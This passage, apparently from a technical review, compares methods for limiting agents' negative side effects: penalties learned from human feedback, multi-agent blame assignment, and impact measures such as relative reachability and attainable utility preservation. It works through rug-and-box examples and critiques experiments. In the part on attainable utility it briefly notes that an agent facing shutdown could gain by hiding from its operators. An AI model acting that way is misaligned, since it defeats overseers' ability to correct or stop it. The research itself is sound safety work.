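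The box-pushing test offered 24 possible changes to the room. After seeing at most five runs, the simulated person found a change that prevented the harm without lengthening the robot's route. Learning from 500 pieces of feedback did not prevent the harm. However, the robot in this comparison had no slack, and its state did not include the surface type. The test therefore shows that changing the room can work where learning is bound to struggle, but it doesn't show that this approach is better in general.

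Shaping also requires someone who is able and allowed to change the surroundings, such as a homeowner who can move a rug. A car owner, however, can't fill the city's potholes. A change that suits one task may get in the way of another, and the researchers' method assumes the robot repeats the same task.

### Several robots at once

The method also does not address harm that robots cause only in combination. One warehouse robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor causes no problem, but several at once can block the way for people. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2025) keeps the lexicographic order but divides the joint penalty among the robots.

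A central monitor computes the penalty for the robots' combined actions. For each robot, it then calculates how much lower the penalty could have been if only the things that robot controls, such as the size of its shelf, had been different. Robots that could have done more to reduce the harm get a larger share of the penalty. Each robot then makes a new plan using its share.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tried this in simulation and on two small wheeled robots making indoor deliveries. The share of states with side effects fell from 40.33 percent under the original plans to 10.33 percent. The layout made some side effects unavoidable. The robot trial is a useful test outside simulation, but mainly of the division of blame and the planning, because the monitor already had a penalty function and the robots did not have to learn one from people.

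### Asking better questions, and getting wrong answers

Each kind of feedback has a weakness, so an agent might do better by combining them. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) describe an agent that groups similar states and asks more questions in the groups where the latest feedback differed most from its predictions. It then chooses a format, such as approval, corrections or demonstrations, based on what it has learned from each format so far, how likely the person is to answer and how much effort an answer takes.

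In four simulated problems, this method reduced side effects as well as or better than the other ways of choosing feedback. As in the earlier results, corrections were the most efficient single format. Demonstrations worked better when the agent combined them with corrections, but it helped to start with demonstrations in one problem and with corrections in another.

Reducing harm raised the task cost. In a city navigation problem with unavoidable harm, the average task cost was 49.18, which was 36 percent above the 36.11 of an agent that ignored side effects and slightly below the 51.37 of one that knew all the penalties. In a problem where the robot had to avoid breaking vases, the cost rose by 75 percent, from 36 to 63, and exceeded even the 54.46 of the fully informed agent. Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that their method does not substantially affect the task, which is hard to accept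 for the vase problem. They used an equally weighted sum instead of ordered objectives, so the planner had no slack to limit the increase in task cost.

None of this work shows how well the method performs when people make mistakes. The JAIR article lists slow and inaccurate human help as a problem for future research, as Saisubramanian did in 2021. Anand and Saisubramanian still assume that feedback is immediate and accurate whenever a person gives it. Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024) also assume perfect feedback in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*.

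Occasional random mistakes may do little damage, because a random forest averages over many examples. Consistent mistakes are more worrying, because more feedback only reinforces them. The results for lenient approval give some idea of the effect, since a person who never notices small splashes would give the same answers as the lenient one in the experiments. The car would keep splashing however much feedback it received.

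## Comparison with impact measures and other methods

An impact measure is a general formula that penalizes an agent for changing the world relative to some baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The agent computes the penalty from its own model, without needing reports of harm, so a robot could in principle steer around a rug before anyone had complained about a dirty one.

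The method of Saisubramanian and colleagues differs from the best-known impact measures in two separate ways: where the penalty comes from and how the planner combines it with the task. Their agent learns the penalty from feedback and gives the task priority, with some slack for reducing side effects. The best-known impact measures calculate the penalty with a formula and combine it with the task reward in a weighted sum.

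Designers can choose the source of the penalty separately from the way they combine it with the task. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) computed an impact penalty from the observed state of the environment, with no human input, and combined it with the task using several rules based on lexicographic order. Anand and Saisubramanian instead learned from feedback and planned with a weighted sum.

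| | Weighted sum | Ordered objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty learned from feedback | Anand and Saisubramanian | Saisubramanian and colleagues |
| Penalty from a general formula | Most impact measures | Vamplew and colleagues |

A flaw in the weighted sum therefore doesn't count against impact measures themselves. Vamplew and colleagues found that ordering the objectives has problems too, because it interacts badly with noisy estimates of how good each action is.

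### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how much harder an agent has made it to reach other states. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

Reach(x, y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps from x to y and the maximum is over all policies. If γ is 1, this is the highest probability of ever getting there. The penalty for being in state s instead of a baseline state b is the average loss of reachability over all states:

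d(s, b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(Reach(b, y) − Reach(s, y), 0)

The agent maximizes its task reward minus β times this penalty.

Suppose the robot's state records whether the rug is clean. The robot can't clean the rug, but it can put everything else back where it was. Half of all states have a clean rug, and the robot can't reach any of them once it has dirtied the rug, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 0.5. On the open floor, the detour around the rug adds 2.22 to the cost. If the robot reaches the rug on its fifth move and incurs the penalty once, the discounted penalty is 0.5 × 0.95⁴, or 0.41. The robot therefore takes the detour only if β is above about 5.5.

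Some older measures depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so they penalized breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability accounts for the size of a change, but its penalties don't match how much an owner would mind. In a room with two rugs, dirtying the first makes half the states unreachable, while dirtying the second makes only another quarter unreachable. Dirtying a doormat also counts as much as dirtying an antique carpet. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, which an agent could learn from human feedback.

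### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use a set of auxiliary goals instead of reachable states. Each goal is a reward function, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the best value the agent can achieve for goal i after taking action a in state s. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing (∅), and the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

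The goals need not resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to avoid side effects in their small grid worlds. They argue that very different goals often depend on the same things. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with the many goals that require a clean factory floor.

Random goals may protect a rug from dirt only weakly, although the case looks similar. A room of 225 cells has 450 combinations of robot position and rug condition. Suppose each goal assigns every combination a random reward between 0 and 1. Ignoring travel time, the best combination is worth 0.998 on average. If the robot loses all the clean-rug combinations, the best one left is worth 0.996 on average, so the penalty is only about 0.2 percent of the total. A designer could choose goals that concern the floor, but would first have to realize that the floor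 matters. Random goals can still work in larger worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, used a single random goal in large worlds based on Conway's Game of Life.

The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent facing shutdown could achieve more by hiding from its operators, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also discourage useful changes.

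### Future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because someone may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. The agent gets an extra reward for remaining able to do it:

extra reward(s) = β D(s) Σ F(i) E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

Each future task i is to reach a particular goal state, which takes Nᵢ(s) steps from state s. F(i) is the probability of task i, and the researchers treat all tasks as equally likely. D(s) is 1 when the current task is over and 1 − γ before that. If the robot delivers its box over a rug it can't clean, it loses the reward for about half of the future tasks, because they require a clean rug.

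On its own, this reward encourages the agent to interfere with others. If a muddy dog is heading for the rug, the robot earns more reward by blocking it. In one test, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a customer, and the agent took the dish off the belt because an eaten dish can't be used in future tasks.

The solution was to add a baseline state b, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The formula then uses the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(b), so the agent gets no credit for tasks that would have become impossible anyway. In deterministic worlds, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

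The researchers also used puzzles in which an agent collects coins and can save time by wedging boxes against walls. With two boxes, an agent with no extra reward caused two side effects per run, and the future-tasks agent caused none. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, but a neural-network approximation averaged 1.04 side effects, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward.

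### A model in which rugs get dirty

These calculations all assume that the robot's state records whether the rug is clean, but in the original problem it does not. In the robot's model, crossing the rug changes only the positions of the robot and the box, so none of the three formulas penalizes the dirt. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) makes the general point that a plan can have real side effects that an inaccurate model fails to predict. A learned penalty requires less of the model, since a feature such as surface type is enough.

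Saisubramanian and colleagues say that earlier methods assume the agent has some prior knowledge of its side effects. This is true of impact measures in a limited sense. The designer has to supply a model in which pushing a box over a rug makes the rug dirty, but doesn't have to specify that dirty rugs are bad.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) describes impact measures as limited to environments such as grid worlds, because advanced agents can't observe the full state of a complex environment. However, the main tests of Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein's learned penalty also used grids.

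### Choosing the baseline

Using the starting state as the baseline penalizes the agent for everything that has changed since, even the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids this problem but can lead the agent to undo its own work. For example, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may then put it back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had not acted. Similarly, if the formula penalizes reversible changes, the robot has a reason to push its box back after delivering it.

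Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. This removes the incentive to undo completed work, but also the incentive to prevent damage that the agent has already set in motion. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and leaving the door open adds no further penalty. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) conclude that researchers still need a baseline that allows helpful undoing but prevents harmful undoing.

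Doing nothing can also be dangerous. On a winding road, a car that does nothing crashes, and spilling coffee on the seats is negligible compared with a crash.

Doing nothing can sometimes be a problem. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that was held up by birds because it didn't know it could edge forward to startle them. An impact measure that compares each action with doing nothing at that moment never penalizes waiting, so it would not get the car moving. A passenger, however, could report the problem right away.

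### Harmless changes and unlimited delay

Saisubramanian and colleagues also object that impact measures may penalize good changes and that they don't limit how much worse the agent does its task. Lindner and colleagues support the first objection with the example of a chemical plant whose controller minimizes the mass of its waste. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Adjusting λ doesn't help, because the plant either shuts down or risks releasing toxic waste. Attainable utility preservation could distinguish good changes from bad ones if the designer chose suitable goals, but the designer would again have to specify what matters.

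The second objection also holds for a fixed weight. If every route crosses the rug, a relative-reachability robot with β above about 29 never delivers its box, because wandering forever costs only 11.97 more than the direct route. Lindner and colleagues add that the useful range of weights can be very narrow, so a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm.

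Designers of impact measures also limit task loss in practice. In the future-tasks experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used the largest weight β that still allowed the agent to earn its full task reward, or at least 90 percent of it for the approximate version of their method. This resembles a slack of zero or 10 percent, but a slack sets the limit directly, while the designer has to find β by trial and error in each environment. Because the agent earned its reward by reaching goals, the limit also protected task completion more than speed. A planner could also apply a slack to an impact measure.

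Saisubramanian and colleagues compare eight methods in a table, and only theirs has all four of the listed advantages. They list attainable utility preservation as unable to handle side effects of different magnitudes, whereas Krakovna and colleagues class it as sensitive to magnitude. Another listed advantage is generalizing what the agent has learned about side effects to new states, but this matters less for a method that can calculate the penalty in any state.

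### Harm that nobody has reported

A learned penalty covers only harm that someone recognizes and reports. A person can sometimes do this before the harm happens, by giving corrections or answering queries, but only if they realize that the box would dirty the rug. If the designers overlooked this, the owner may too until the rug is dirty.

Correcting an agent's reward function after a side effect has occurred may be too late. Turner and colleagues point out that a corrected reward function doesn't repair expensive equipment that a factory robot has already broken. The side effects in the JAIR experiments were also irreversible for the agent.

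Feedback about rugs also doesn't teach the robot to avoid vases. A robot with an impact measure and a good enough model could avoid both without any feedback. Krakovna and colleagues are unsure how well human oversight could teach an agent a general rule for avoiding side effects. They expect a built-in penalty to be more reliable, but did not test this.

Impact measures have the greatest advantage when harm is permanent. A splashed pedestrian eventually dries off, so the splash makes no state permanently unreachable. Relative reachability with γ = 1 would therefore give it no penalty, even though it is the worst side effect in the driving problem and anyone who saw it could report it.

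### Whose options count?

The three formulas above measure only what the agent itself can still do. Suppose a tall robot puts a box on a high shelf. The robot has lost almost nothing, because it can easily get the box down again, but the owner may not be able to reach it. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues argue that an agent should explicitly consider its effects on others, and they reward it according to how well others can expect to do in the future. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues likewise define side effects by how a plan affects the agency of others.

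This is a convincing criticism of measures based on the agent's own abilities, but the designer now has to estimate what other people will want to do. Feedback doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, for example if it comes only from a car's passengers and not from pedestrians.

### Other ways to infer what people want

In inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the agent treats its reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted. It considers other reward functions that fit the evidence from training and acts cautiously where they differ. A robot whose designer considered only bare floors might therefore avoid rugs. But Krakovna and colleagues note that such an agent also avoids beneficial new situations. The method doesn't help if the reward function was already wrong in training.

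Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh (2018) instead let the agent ask which features of its surroundings it may change. The agent first looks for a plan that changes none of the features it is unsure about, and asks only if no such plan exists. If the rug's condition is one of these features, the robot takes the detour without asking, however long it is. In a later version, the agent stops working if side effects are unavoidable. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore consider this approach unsuitable when the agent should finish its task with as little harm as possible.

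Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) infer preferences from the state of the world before the agent acts. For example, a clean rug in a busy room suggests that somebody looks after it. Because this method uses the starting state as its baseline, Krakovna and colleagues expect it to encourage the agent to interfere with changes it didn't cause.

### The "RR" experiment

The JAIR experiments include one comparison with an agent labeled "RR", after relative reachability. The agent maximizes the task reward minus 0.8 times a measure of deviation. The published relative reachability method measures deviation as the loss of reachability, but Saisubramanian and colleagues considered a direct comparison infeasible because their setting violates that method's assumptions. They instead calculated deviation using a model of side effects that the agent had learned through random queries.

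This agent did poorly however many queries it made. With a perfect model of side effects, it did much better and sometimes came close to matching the fully informed Oracle agent.

The experiment compares a modified weighted sum with ordered objectives. It doesn't measure how well relative reachability detects harm, because the agent got its information about harm from human feedback. The choice of the weight β weakens even the comparison it does make. Saisubramanian and colleagues tried only values from 0.1 to 0.9 because the task has priority, but a weight below 1 doesn't put the task first when the two objectives have different units. They don't specify the scale of the deviation. If the deviation is the penalty itself, a weight of 0.8 makes one severe side effect as bad as eight extra moves. If it is a score from 0 to 1, crossing two rug cells in the short corridor adds only 1.27 to the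 weighted sum, so the robot crosses them to avoid a detour that adds 2.22. Krakovna and colleagues had tried weights from 0.1 to 300 and chosen the best for each environment.

It's also odd that more queries didn't help, because the agent had so few kinds of situation to learn about that 7,000 exact answers should have made its model nearly perfect. The lexicographic planner did well with 500. The researchers don't explain why the weighted sum needed a perfect model to do well.

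### Combining a formula with feedback

Krakovna and colleagues suggest using an impact measure as the agent's initial estimate of what people want, then refining that estimate with feedback. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. Its method adjusts the penalty's weight after each observed outcome, which limits the long-run rate of violations rather than the loss on the task.

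Lindner and colleagues propose that a high impact score could prompt the agent to ask for feedback instead of penalizing the action directly. A robot about to dirty a rug for the first time would stop and ask. The owner could protect an antique carpet but let the robot cross a doormat, which would prevent the first accident without ruling out harmless changes. The robot would still need a model in which rugs can get dirty.
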